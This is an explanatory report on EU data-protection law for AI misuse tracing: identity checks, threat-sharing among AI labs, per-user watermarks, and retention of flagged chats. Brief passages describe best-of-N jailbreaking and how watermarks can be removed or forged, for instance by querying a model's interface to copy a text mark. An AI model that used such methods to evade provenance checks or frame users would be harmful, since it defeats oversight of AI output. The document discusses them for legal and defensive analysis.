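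Anthropic's identity checks are closer to misuse tracing. According to its help page *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic asks for an original government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Its supplier, Persona Identities, collects and holds the images, and Anthropic can view them, for example to review an appeal. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that the policy due to take effect on 8 July also covers a facial geometry template, a set of measurements computed from the face. A spokesperson said the checks gave a small group of users, whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, a way to appeal. By September, Anthropic was saying that it required the checks for access when it detected signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail.

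The facial template matters most under the GDPR. A photograph is not automatically biometric data, so an employee who compares a selfie with a passport by eye handles ordinary personal data. Software that measures both faces to confirm a match produces biometric data, and Article 9 prohibits using such data to identify a person uniquely unless an exception applies. According to the EDPB's 2022 guidelines on police use of facial recognition, this covers checking one face against one document as well as searching for a face among many. Companies sometimes argue that it covers only searching, but the EDPB's reasoning would apply equally to them.

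Explicit consent is the only exception likely to fit, and it must be freely given. A user who must choose between a face scan and losing the account does not consent freely unless the company offers a reasonable alternative, such as a video call with an employee or an electronic identity scheme. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal contained a new exception for biometric verification, but only where the user has sole control of the biometric data or the means of checking them. Verification could qualify if the user's phone compares the face and sends back a yes or no, but not if a supplier stores the selfie.

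A company remains responsible for data that a supplier stores for it. Anthropic accepts that it is the controller and that Persona works on its instructions, but it also allows Persona to use the data to improve its fraud prevention. If Persona does this for all its clients, it is arguably pursuing its own purpose, which would make it a controller too, and it would need its own Article 9 exception. Leaks are also a real risk, because stored passport scans are a valuable target for attackers. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that attackers might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users through a contractor that reviewed age appeals.

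Identity checks also give a company a new way to link accounts, stronger than any card or address. A company that allows only one organisation per identity document must keep a record of the documents it has seen, but it can store a keyed hash of each document number and delete the scan. Comparing every new selfie with all earlier ones would find more banned users, but it would treat every customer as a suspect, as the Bavarian authority objected in the Worldcoin case.

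### Sharing a pattern and sharing a person

Attackers who lose their accounts with one company often move to another, so companies gain a lot by warning each other. The main channel for AI companies is the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. Its members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists what they may share:

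- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards)
- threats, including attack methods, technical indicators and "potential threat actors"
- dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons

Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, including profiling threat actors. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the companies have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols and plan to try sharing with companies outside the forum. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies also use the forum to detect attempts to copy their models.

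The forum designed its legal arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, and its brief does not mention personal data. Most of what the brief describes, such as jailbreaks, does not identify anyone and so needs no privacy rules. But a threat actor can be a person, and information about them may then be personal data. The table shows how the GDPR would treat different things a company might share about the phishing case.

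| What the company shares | Personal data for the recipient? | What the GDPR would require |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of the phishing template and the rhythm of the requests | No, if the company removes names and account details | Nothing |
| The attackers' web domain or rented server | Only if it leads to an individual | A check of who is behind it |
| IP addresses | Often | A legal basis, and an expiry date, because addresses pass to other users |
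| Hashed email addresses or phone numbers | Yes, if the recipient can match them to its customers | A legal basis, and a ban on using them for anything else |
| A name with an accusation | Yes | Strong evidence, and possibly a national law that permits it under Article 10 |

Anthropic divided information this way in its September report. In a case about fake dating apps, it published domains and servers that it believed the operators controlled, but gave details of the app-store publishers only to Apple and Google. The report also included the online aliases of a French-speaking hacker. An alias that one person uses consistently can be personal data even if nobody knows the person's name, so publishing it would need the same justification as publishing a name.

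A company that receives a suspect's details normally becomes a separate controller. It needs its own legal basis, must tell the person where the data came from unless an exception applies, and is responsible for what it does with the data. It should respond to the warning by checking its own records. If it bans people automatically because another company has flagged them, both companies may break the rules on automated decisions. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), the Court held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it. The same could apply to a shared fraud score. If the first company later finds that the link was wrong, it must tell every recipient, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

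The organisation that runs the exchange may also be responsible. In a 2024 case about IAB Europe, an advertising trade body, the Court held that an organisation that sets the rules for how its members handle data can be a joint controller with them, even if it never sees the data. The Frontier Model Forum sets categories and permitted uses, so it could also be a joint controller if members shared personal data under its agreement. Its defence would be that its rules only limit what members may do.

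Shared blacklists are the riskiest form of sharing because only a few companies offer the most capable models, so one mistake could cost a person access to all of them. Banks have faced this problem for longer and have rules for it that AI companies lack. Dutch banks share a warning register under a protocol that the national data protection authority has licensed. An employee who checks a customer sees only whether there is a match, and the security department then asks the bank that made the entry for the reasons. EU rules for banks that share information about suspected money laundering also apply from July 2027.

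The closest provision is Article 29 of the NIS2 Directive, the EU's cybersecurity law, which encourages companies to exchange technical indicators and information about threat actors. According to the directive's preamble, security work can involve IP and email addresses. These provisions fit warnings about stolen API keys. They are a weaker basis for sharing data about customers who paid for their accounts but broke the terms by training a model on the answers, because that conduct threatens the company's business more than anyone's network.

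Antitrust law gives companies another reason to share patterns of misuse rather than customers' identities. FDD (2026), a US think tank, notes that American regulators said in 2014 that cooperation on cybersecurity was unlikely to break antitrust law, but that this assurance did not cover information that could reveal business details or affect prices. That exception applies to a list of a competitor's customers but not to a prompt template.

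### When the other company is outside the EU

The GDPR restricts sending personal data to countries outside the European Economic Area, and most members of the Frontier Model Forum are American. The restriction applies even if the sender and recipient are both in the United States. On the EDPB's reading, an American company that is subject to the GDPR for a user in Spain makes a transfer if it passes her email address to an American competitor. The user does not make a transfer when she types her address into the company's website, because she supplies it herself.

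The simplest route for sending personal data from the EU to an American company is the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, under which the Commission treats companies that certify their compliance as protecting the data adequately. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the framework in September 2025, and the claimant appealed. If the recipient has not certified, the companies can sign the Commission's standard contractual clauses, and the sender must check whether the recipient's national law would undermine them. Under either route, the sharing itself must also be lawful.

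Government agencies cannot certify under the framework, so a lab would need one of the GDPR's narrow exceptions to send them the details of suspects in the EU. The exception for legal claims, for example, covers occasional disclosures but not a permanent feed. The NSA, CISA and FBI urge labs to correlate activity across model providers, cloud platforms and API resellers, and call for information-sharing that includes the US government. The White House also plans to pass information about copying campaigns to AI companies, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. A lab can exchange descriptions of attacks with an agency without transferring personal data.

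## Can a watermark or provenance record identify the user?

A provider sometimes has to trace misuse starting from a file that somebody has found. Suppose the gang behind the 40 phishing accounts also generates a picture of a bank employee's identity badge and attaches it to the emails, and a victim sends the picture to the provider. An ordinary watermark can show that the provider's system made the picture, and a user-level watermark can also show which account requested it. EU law requires only a mark that shows AI was involved. A provider that also embeds a code for the user needs a justification under the GDPR, and it will often lack one because it can usually identify the account from its own records.

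### What does Article 50(2) require?

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to put machine-readable marks on the outputs, so that software can detect that AI generated or altered them. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The provision contains no rule about the person who requested the output.

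The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December 2026 (Lewis Silkin, 2026). In *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, Jarovsky (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A provider therefore cannot cite Article 50(2) as a legal obligation to embed a user's code. It would have to rely on legitimate interests and show that the code is necessary. Rules in California, China and India require more information in the file than Article 50(2) does.

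The marks that large providers have described stay within the EU requirement. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the method for text. A language model often has several equally good next words, such as "overcast" and "grey", and normally picks one using a random number. With the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine that number. The text reads the same, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices fit it. Anthropic does not tie the key to a user and says that nobody can recover a person, an organisation or a chat from the mark. The signed note that Claude attaches to image files doesn't identify the user either.

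OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes how the company combines signed metadata with Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark for images and audio. The metadata uses C2PA, an industry standard for recording where a file came from. It can hold more detail than the watermark, but a screenshot or a change of file format can remove it. The watermark survives more of these changes. OpenAI's public verification tool checks for both but does not identify who created the content.

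These assurances cover the marks only. A provider whose watermark identifies nobody may still have a log that does.

### How a code for each user works

Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Watermark-Based Attribution of AI-Generated Content*, carried out the first systematic study of marks that point to a user. Their method has four steps:

1. The provider assigns each new user a code, which is a string of bits (zeros and ones), and stores it in a table next to the account.
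2. When the user generates an image, an encoder alters the image slightly so that it carries the code.
3. When somebody finds a suspicious image, a decoder extracts a string of bits from it. Compression and editing may have changed some of them.
4. The provider compares the extracted bits with every code in the table. If the best match reaches a threshold, the provider attributes the image to that user. Otherwise it concludes that its system did not make the image.

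Jiang and colleagues mostly used 64 bits and a threshold of 90%, which means that at least 58 bits must match.

The codes also have to differ enough from each other. In the experiments, the most similar codes had about 50 of their 64 bits in common. Suppose an extracted string matches Anna's code in 58 places, and Ben's code agrees with Anna's in 50. The string could match Ben's code in at most 56 places, the 50 where the two codes agree and the 6 where the string differs from Anna's. That is below the threshold, so the provider cannot confuse the two users. Finding the most dissimilar code for each new user is computationally very hard, so the researchers wrote an algorithm that finds a good one quickly.

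The test used 100,000 simulated users and images from Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and DALL-E 2. When the images were unaltered, the method correctly attributed more than 94% of images for every user, and at least 98% for more than 99.9% of users. Ordinary JPEG compression did little damage to the watermark until it also visibly degraded the image. But an attacker with a copy of the decoder could remove the watermark completely without harming the image. An attacker who could only send queries to a detector could also remove it, but this substantially reduced the image's quality.

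Text is harder to mark this way because it has much less room to hide information. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's mark catches about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 English words) when OpenAI sets the detector to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text. After someone changes a quarter of the words, it catches 17%. That mark gives only a yes-or-no result. Telling 100,000 users apart takes at least 17 bits, and a billion users takes 30, before any allowance for errors. A phishing email is often shorter than 150 words, so a user's code would probably not survive in it, or even fit.

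A provider might try to avoid this limit by giving each user a separate key and testing a suspicious email against all of them. But if each test has a 1% false-positive rate, an email written without AI would match about 1,000 of 100,000 users. Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024), however, designed text watermarks that can trace individual users, and even groups who combine their outputs to hide the source. These watermarks still need enough text to work.

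### How often does chance produce a match?

A watermark decoder extracts bits from any image, including a photograph that was not made or edited with AI. If those bits are random, they will occasionally resemble a user's code.

Of the 2^64 possible strings of 64 bits, 83,278,001 match a given user's code in at least 58 places, so the chance that an unmarked image matches that user is about 4.5 in a trillion. But the provider compares the image with every user, so the chance of at least one match is 1 − (1 − p)^s, where p is the chance for one user and s is the number of users. For small probabilities this is close to p times s.

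The calculation assumes that the bits from unmarked images are perfectly random. Jiang and colleagues found that some bits came out as 1, or as 0, more than half the time. Their formula therefore assumes that each bit matches a user's code with a probability slightly above one half, which they set at 55% when calculating results for 100 million users. The table applies their formula under both assumptions.

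| Number of codes the provider searches | Chance of a false match if the bits are random | Upper limit if each bit matches with 55% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 in 5.5 billion | 1 in 40 million |
| 100,000 | 4.5 in ten million | 0.006% |
| 100 million | 0.045% | 6% |
| 1 billion | 0.45% | 46% |

The last column shows the worst case, and Jiang and colleagues measured fewer false matches than their formula allows. But they tested only 1,000 unmarked images, so even if none had matched, the true error rate could have been as high as about 0.3%. A provider would need a much larger test before it could rely on the small numbers in the table.

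The size of the search matters as much as the quality of the watermark. A provider with a billion users that checked a million unmarked images would name an innocent user about 4,500 times, even with perfectly random bits. If it already suspected the 40 phishing accounts and compared the badge picture only with their codes, a coincidental match would be almost impossible. The figure of 4.5 in a trillion applies only if the investigator had one person in mind from the start, so an investigator who finds a name by searching a billion codes should never quote it.

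A provider can reduce false matches by requiring more bits to match, but it will then miss more genuine ones. If each bit of a 64-bit code has a 95% chance of surviving compression, a threshold of 58 matching bits would catch about 96% of marked images, while a threshold of 62 would catch 37%. Longer codes work better in theory. With 128 bits and the same threshold of about 90%, the chance of a false match among a billion users would be below one in ten trillion. But hiding more bits can also introduce more errors. For one method that Jiang and colleagues tested, accuracy fell slightly when the code grew from 64 to 80 bits.

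### What does a match prove?

A user's code is personal data as long as the provider can look up whose it is, so the GDPR's accuracy principle applies to matching an output to a user, just as it applies to linking accounts. The provider therefore needs stronger evidence for a match that could lead to a ban or a police report than for one that leads only to a second check.

A correct match can also mislead, because a code shows that an account generated some version of an image, not who published it or what others did to it first. Somebody could download a harmless AI portrait from a stranger's page, add a defamatory caption and post it, and the code would still lead to the stranger. A more robust watermark is more likely to survive this kind of reuse. If someone generates an image with a stolen account, the code likewise leads to the account's owner. Even marks without a user's code cause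 disputes about what they prove. City AM's *Even Claude says AI watermarking is no 'silver bullet'* reports criticism from Claude users who fear that the mark will make their own writing look AI-assisted because the chatbot later edited it.

Someone may also forge a watermark to incriminate another person. Jiang and colleagues consider forgery easy for an attacker with full access to the watermarking system, but difficult for one who does not know the victim's code. They cite an attack that succeeded against older methods, whose hidden pattern does not depend on the image, but failed against newer ones that adapt the pattern to each image. A user who publicly posts many AI images marked with an older method would give a forger plenty of material. Text marks may be more vulnerable. A United Nations University article reports that in 2024 ETH Zurich researchers reconstructed text-marking schemes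 by querying a model's public interface, and could then add the mark to human-written text with over 80% success for less than $50. Copying a general mark makes a person's work look like AI output, but copying a mark that contains a user's code could frame that user for fraud.

A study for the European Commission (2026) counts resistance to forgery as part of a text mark's reliability. The risk of forgery makes it hard for a single mark both to show the public that AI made an image and to identify the user. Public checking works best when many people have the detector, but a mark used to accuse someone is trustworthy only if almost nobody has it.

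As with linked accounts, a provider should record a match only as a suspicion, along with the number of matching bits, the number of codes searched and the estimated chance of a coincidence. The provider should then check whether the account generated that image. It can do this only if it has kept some record of the account's outputs, and that record may have been enough to identify the account without the code.

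### What does the Transparency Code require?

Independent experts drafted the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which describes one way to comply with Article 50. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate. Signatories can rely on its measures, while other companies have to prove to each national authority that their own methods are good enough. About 190 organisations had signed by mid-August, according to Anthropic. City AM reports that xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, was the only major developer of language models that did not sign.

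In the Code, "will" marks measures that signatories must take to comply, while "may" and "encouraged" mark optional ones.

Signatories to the Code will attach signed, time-stamped metadata that records whether AI generated or manipulated a file, if the format allows it. The Code encourages them to add the system's name, the company and the time of creation, "without including privacy-sensitive or business-sensitive information". If sensitive information is strictly necessary, or if the user asks to include it (as a photographer might to sign a picture), the signatory must comply with data protection law and should preferably put that information in a separate part of the metadata.

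The time of creation helps the provider identify a user. If a service generates 10 million images a day, a signed time accurate to the second could let the provider narrow its search to the roughly 116 images made in that second. An outsider without the provider's records cannot do this.

Signatories will also add an invisible watermark to everything except very short text. The Code does not repeat the privacy condition for this watermark, so it does not expressly rule out including a user code. But if the watermark contains additional information, another measure requires signatories to include it in the results of their detection tools, which are usually open to the public. Read literally, this would show the user code to anyone who uploaded the content. A provider could reply that the Code also requires detection to comply with data protection law, but keeping user codes out of the public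 watermark would be simpler.

Logging and content fingerprinting are optional under the Code, and they are not enough on their own to comply with Article 50(2). A signatory that uses them accepts several limits:

- The log may cover only output data.
- The logging must respect media freedom and the protection of journalists' sources.
- Users must be able to read the logging policy and control what the provider logs, who can access it and how long the provider keeps it.
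- The provider must delete logs that contain outputs as soon as they have served their purpose.

The Code adds that none of this creates a general commitment to log, monitor or retain prompts, so a provider cannot cite the Code as a reason to store every user's conversations.

These limits make the Code's log a poor tool for tracing misuse. The log is meant to show whether the provider's system made a given file, and an account number is not output data. A phisher who can switch off the logging will do so. A provider that wants to identify who generated the badge picture needs a separate log with its own purpose and legal basis. It should describe the two logs separately to users, because otherwise it would promise them control over logging and then withhold it.

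The Code is strictest about detection tools. A company that receives a file for checking must delete it as soon as the check ends. It may keep minimal data, such as traffic logs, for a limited time to prevent abuse. The Code also encourages tools that need only a derivative of the file, from which the company cannot work out the content. These rules protect people who have nothing to do with the original user. For example, a reporter who uploads a leaked picture to find out whether it is genuine reveals to the company which story she is working on.

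### WITNESS's proposal to separate tools from people

WITNESS, a human rights organisation that helps people use video as evidence, proposed in its *Input to the Second Draft of the Code of Practice* that provenance data be divided into two categories. System provenance covers the tools, models and operations used to produce a file, and their order. Personal provenance covers anything that leads to an individual, an original source file or identifying circumstances. WITNESS wanted to make system provenance mandatory and to protect personal provenance by default. It argued that the draft made both optional, apparently in part to protect privacy, and so gave up information about tools that was useful and threatened nobody.

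WITNESS also considered the GDPR insufficient on its own, because companies disagree about what counts as personal data in signed metadata. Countries without a comparable law may copy the Code, including its gaps. The Code's final text is closer to WITNESS's position on privacy than to its position on system provenance.

| Question | Final Code | WITNESS's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Must the file record which tools and operations produced it? | No, but the Code encourages it | Yes, as far as technically feasible |
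| May the file contain data about the user? | Only if strictly necessary or at the user's request | Only if strictly necessary or the user chooses it |
| What happens to personal data already in a file's metadata? | Signatories try to preserve existing metadata markings, with no express exception for personal data | The company may remove personal data on request or when the record does not need them |

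The missing exception could leave companies with conflicting instructions. Suppose a photographer in a conflict zone uses an AI tool to blur faces in a picture whose metadata contains her name. If the name is part of the existing markings, under the Code the company should try to preserve them. The GDPR takes precedence over a voluntary code, so the company should still remove the name if she has a right to its erasure. But WITNESS is right that a clear exception would remove the conflict.

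The proposal's weakness is that its two categories overlap. A precise time or an unusual sequence of tools can identify someone in a small newsroom, even though it describes only the software. WITNESS's category of "identifying circumstances" might cover such cases, but then a company would have to judge each file separately, which is difficult for software that marks millions of files a day. A mandatory record could work if it contained only coarse information, such as the date but not the exact time.

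### Does tracing need a code inside the content?

A provider that wants to trace the badge picture could write the user's name or account number into readable metadata, or hide a code for the user in a watermark. It could also leave user data out of the picture and look the picture up in its own records.

Readable metadata is the easiest option to reject. Under Article 25 of the GDPR, a company must ensure that its default settings do not make personal data accessible to an indefinite number of people without the person's involvement. A default that writes the user's name into a file they will post online exposes the name in this way. The metadata would not help identify the phishers either, since they can delete it or take a screenshot.

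A provider can look up a text output, such as a phishing email, by searching its log for the wording. For images, it can use a content fingerprint. One simple method shrinks the picture to a grid of grey squares, nine across and eight down, and records which square is brighter in each pair of neighbours in a row, giving 64 bits. A resized or recompressed copy gives nearly the same 64 bits, so the provider can match it to the original without storing the image. To link the image to an account, it needs only an account number next to each fingerprint. The Code suggests direct logging for text and fingerprinting for images and sound.

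The best argument for hidden user codes is data minimisation. A table of codes has one row per user and does not record what anyone has made. By contrast, a service that generates 10 million images a day and keeps fingerprints for 90 days holds 900 million records, each linked to a person. If the GDPR's purpose is to make companies hold less data, the table seems to fit it better. The code also still works after the provider has deleted its logs, and it can survive some edits that would stop a simple fingerprint from matching.

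There are stronger arguments against the codes:

- The provider still needs some record of outputs to check a match, for the reasons given above, so the table does not replace the log.
- The code marks every image by every user, almost all of whom have done nothing wrong. A fingerprint log also covers everyone, but it stays with the provider and the provider can delete it.
- A code that works after the logs are gone defeats the reason for deleting them.
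- For text, a log works on a single short email, and a user's code probably does not.

A lookup will therefore usually achieve the same result less intrusively, and the necessity test requires the provider to use it. The provider would have a better case for hidden codes if it could show that offenders regularly alter their images enough to defeat fingerprints but not watermarks, and that the harm is serious. Child abuse images might meet those conditions. The badge picture probably would not, because the victim received the gang's own file and a fingerprint should find it.

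A provider that embeds user-identifying codes must tell its users. The codes are invisible, so users can't discover them, and a general statement that the company "marks AI content" would suggest a mark that doesn't identify the user.

### Journalists, dissidents and marks that nobody can recall

Many colour printers add a pattern of tiny yellow dots to each page that encodes the printer's serial number and the time of printing. In 2017 the news site The Intercept published a scan of a classified report from the US National Security Agency, and security researchers decoded the dots. Anyone with the published scan could find the printer and the time in this way. The agency's own records were enough to identify the source, however. According to the FBI's affidavit, they showed that six people had printed the report and that one of them, Reality Winner, had been in email contact with the news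 site from her work computer.

A user-level watermark could expose people in the same way, because all of a user's images carry the same code. If a satirist in an authoritarian country posts an AI-generated birthday card under her own name, anyone who can read the code could identify her as the maker of anonymous pictures mocking the president. Jiang and colleagues suggest that only trusted parties, such as the provider or a designated authority, should be able to verify the codes. That protects users only if the decoder stays secret and the trusted party can refuse a government's demands.

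The Code's protection for journalists' sources applies to logging, but a provider cannot treat journalists differently in a watermark without first collecting more data about its users to find out who the journalists are. Leaving user codes out of everyone's watermarks avoids this problem.

A lookup in the provider's logs can also expose the user, because a government can order the provider to search them. But the provider can contest the order, or reject it if the government has no authority over the company, and it has nothing to hand over once it has deleted the records. These safeguards don't protect identifying information embedded in an image that is already on thousands of computers.

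If a user asks the provider to erase her data, the provider can delete her row in the table, and her code then no longer leads to her account. The copies in circulation still carry the code, so they can still be linked to one another as the work of one user. The deletion can also be undone if the provider computed each code from the user ID with a plain hash function. Jiang and colleagues tried computing codes with a hash function. With a plain hash, the provider could recompute the code after deleting the table, and so could anyone else who knew or guessed the ID. If the decoder leaked years later, anyone who had it could read the codes in every image the provider had ever marked, including those of users who had closed their accounts.

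Using a new random code for each image would prevent outsiders from linking one image to another. But a service that generates 10 million images a day would then issue 3.65 billion codes in a year, and the chance that an unmarked image matches one of them would rise to about 1.6%, even with random bits. The provider would need longer codes to reduce that chance. It would also again have a record for every image, which is the log that the codes were supposed to replace.

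Metadata is easier to remove than a watermark, but the Code makes its removal less likely. It encourages online platforms to preserve the metadata of AI-generated content and requires signatories' terms of use to prohibit people from intentionally removing metadata markings. A dissident who removed a picture's metadata before publishing it could therefore breach the terms of the tool that made the picture. The Code recommends keeping personal details in a separate part of the metadata, which would reduce this conflict because she could delete her name and leave the AI mark in place.

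## How long may conversations and misuse flags be kept?

A provider can match the gang's badge picture to an account only while it still has the log. The GDPR sets no fixed retention period. Its storage limitation principle, in Article 5(1)(e), lets a company keep data that identify people only as long as its purposes require, so the company has to choose a period and justify it. Business services commonly keep prompts for 30 days to look for misuse, which is fairly easy to justify. Some providers keep flagged chats for two years or more, but they have not published an adequate justification for keeping them that long.

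### How does a company justify a period?

The company has to set a retention period for each purpose and tell users either the period or the criteria used to set it. A lawful copy can become unlawful if the company keeps it too long. In *Digi*, a Hungarian internet provider kept its test database for nearly 18 months, until a hacker got in and reported the weakness. The EU Court of Justice held that a company may not keep such a copy longer than the tests and repairs require.

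The argument for keeping unflagged chats is that some misuse can be seen only by looking across many of them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. An OpenAI manager quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) described a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another.

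These examples give reasons for storing chats, but not for choosing 30 days over 10 or 60. A provider could use its own past cases to choose the period. Suppose it has caught 200 campaigns, of which 150 became visible within 7 days of the first harmful request, 190 within 30 days and 194 within 90. Keeping chats for 30 days instead of 7 would catch 40 more campaigns. Keeping them for 90 days would catch only four more than that, and a service with 10 million chats a day would then hold 900 million chats instead of 300 million. On those figures, 30 days is defensible and 90 is not, at least for ordinary fraud. However, a company that deletes chats after 30 days rarely discovers a campaign that takes 60 days to show, so its past cases may undercount slow campaigns. It could check by keeping a small sample of chats for longer.

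A single chat can also have two retention periods, one for each purpose. A provider may keep a two-year-old conversation so that the user can reread it, but this doesn't entitle the provider to run a new misuse classifier over it, since the period for safety use may have ended long before.

### What do providers keep from personal accounts?

The table draws on OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, and Google's help page on the settings of its Gemini chatbot. The three-year period for Gemini comes from an older Google privacy notice (2025), though Terms.Law, a website that reviews privacy terms, reports the same figure.

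| Service | Saved chats | Chats the user deletes | What stays longer | Date of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Europe | Until the user deletes them; temporary chats up to 30 days | Removed within 30 days | Content or accounts banned for misuse, with no fixed limit | 24 August 2026 |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | No fixed limit; up to 5 years in de-identified form if the user allows training | Removed within 30 days | Flagged chats up to 2 years; their classifier scores up to 7 years | Undated |
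| Gemini | 18 months unless the user changes the setting; 72 hours with history switched off | Removal starts at once, with no stated deadline | Chats that human reviewers have read, up to 3 years | Undated; 3-year period from 24 March 2025 |

When a user deletes a chat, any file from it saved to ChatGPT's library stays there until the user deletes the file separately, according to OpenAI's undated help page *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

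Keeping saved chats until the user deletes them suits active users but is harder to defend for abandoned accounts. In November 2022 the French data protection authority fined the chat service Discord €800,000, partly because it had no retention policy. Its database contained nearly 2.5 million French accounts unused for more than three years. During the investigation, Discord agreed to delete accounts after two years of inactivity.

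Anthropic keeps chats for up to two years if its automated systems flag them. Whether that is reasonable depends on how often the flags are wrong. The earlier hypothetical classifier flags 90 phishing chats and about 10,000 innocent ones a day, so after two years the provider would hold roughly 66,000 phishing chats and 7.3 million innocent ones. The more accurate classifier wrongly flags about 100 chats a day, which would leave 73,000 innocent chats after two years. A provider could justify two years much more easily if it deleted each chat as soon as a reviewer cleared it and set a short deadline for unreviewed flags.

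Anthropic's seven-year period for scores is the hardest to defend. A score reveals less than a conversation, and an old one might help a provider recognise a repeat offender. But if Anthropic deletes the chat after two years and keeps the score for another five, neither the user nor Anthropic can check whether the score was right. The Court of Justice has also ruled against long retention by a private company. In December 2023 it held that the credit agency SCHUFA could not keep records of people's discharge from their debts for longer than the public insolvency register did. The register deleted them after six months, while SCHUFA kept them for three years. The case is only an analogy, because no public register sets a limit for misuse scores.

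Google disconnects reviewed chats from the user's account, so they remain when the user deletes their chat history. But a chat's contents can still identify the user, as happened with AOL's search logs, and the right to erasure would then still apply to that chat.

### Who decides when the customer is a business?

The provider is a processor for the bank's customer-service assistant, so it may use the messages only on the bank's documented instructions. When the contract ends, it must delete or return them unless EU or national law requires it to keep them. Abuse monitoring is hard to fit into this arrangement because the provider wants to monitor the bank's traffic for its own purposes.

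The EDPB's guidelines on controllers and processors treat the length of storage as one of the "essential means" that only a controller may decide. They also allow a processor to offer a standard service, as long as the customer makes the final decision to accept it. Providers can therefore argue that, by signing a contract that describes the monitoring, the bank instructs them to monitor. That argument is plausible for logs kept for 30 days to protect the bank against stolen passwords. It is much less plausible if the provider keeps flagged messages after the bank has asked for their deletion, or uses them to investigate other customers. In those cases the provider is probably a controller itself and has to justify how long it keeps the data.

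The bank also has an interest in settling whether the provider is a separate controller. If it is, the bank is disclosing its customers' messages to another company, so it needs a legal basis for the disclosure and must name the provider, or at least the type of recipient, in its privacy notice. The contract should state who decides on monitoring, what the provider stores, who may read it and when the provider deletes it.

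The published terms differ mainly in how much the provider stores before anything looks suspicious. The table uses the documentation pages of OpenAI, Google Cloud and Microsoft, and Anthropic's *API and data retention*. Microsoft's page describes the storage but doesn't say how many days it lasts, so the 30-day figure comes from a Microsoft moderator's forum answer, Singh's *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* (2025).

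| Service | Prompts and answers stored to look for misuse | Flagged content | Date of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days, including classifier results | Longer if reasonably necessary to protect the service or others | After 24 September 2026 |
| Claude API | None by default; 30 days for the most capable models | Up to 2 years | November 2026 |
| Google Cloud | None by default; up to 30 days for models classed as "Advanced AI" | Prompts up to 90 days | Undated |
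| Microsoft Foundry (models that Microsoft hosts, including OpenAI's) | None for automated review | A sample for human reviewers, up to 30 days | 3 October 2025; 30-day figure from February 2025 |

These periods cover only misuse monitoring. Features that store files or conversation history often keep them until the customer deletes them. In ChatGPT Enterprise, workspace owners set the period, with a minimum of 90 days, according to OpenAI.

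The roles are more complicated when a customer uses a model through a cloud company. Anthropic says that it is the processor on its own platform, but that Amazon is the processor for Claude on Amazon's Bedrock service and Google is the processor for the version that Google manages. Anthropic also says that data retained on Google's platform stay in Google's environment. But Google Cloud tells customers that they must share prompts and responses with Anthropic for abuse monitoring if they use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The two statements may concern different versions of the service. A bank that has promised to keep its customers' messages with one supplier should get written confirmation of which statement applies to the version it uses.

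### What does a zero-retention contract leave out?

Under a zero-retention contract, the provider doesn't store a customer's prompts or answers after processing the request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds that OpenAI staff cannot review the content. Banks and hospitals buy these contracts because they simplify nearly every retention question. Microsoft offers approved customers a similar arrangement, and they can confirm that storage is off by checking the "ContentLogging" setting.

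"Zero" has exceptions, however:

- OpenAI scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse and keeps suspected matches for a person to check, because US law requires it to report such material.
- OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models, after written notice, to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then store and read content that its classifiers flag.
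- Anthropic may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years whatever the contract says about retention.

Since 9 June 2026 Anthropic has also required 30 days of data storage for the models it calls Covered Models, which include Claude Fable 5 and its successors. Axios quotes Anthropic predicting that the decision would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". OpenAI responded in August with Private Safety Processing. Either the customer stores the data, or OpenAI stores it and the customer holds the encryption keys. Automated checks send OpenAI only a narrow safety signal. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a comparable system in September. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their internal applications, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

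Both systems still store conversations for a time, but they let the customer control the storage or the encryption keys. If such a system catches the same attacks, a provider will struggle to show, under the GDPR's necessity test, that it needs a copy of those customers' data that its own staff can read. It would have a better argument for customers it knows little about. Anthropic's system sends its warnings to the customer, which helps when a thief has stolen a bank employee's login but not when the customer is the phishing gang.

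### When the law requires storage

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that assesses people's creditworthiness, to be able to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the providers of these systems and the organisations using them to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Legislators have postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 at the earliest.

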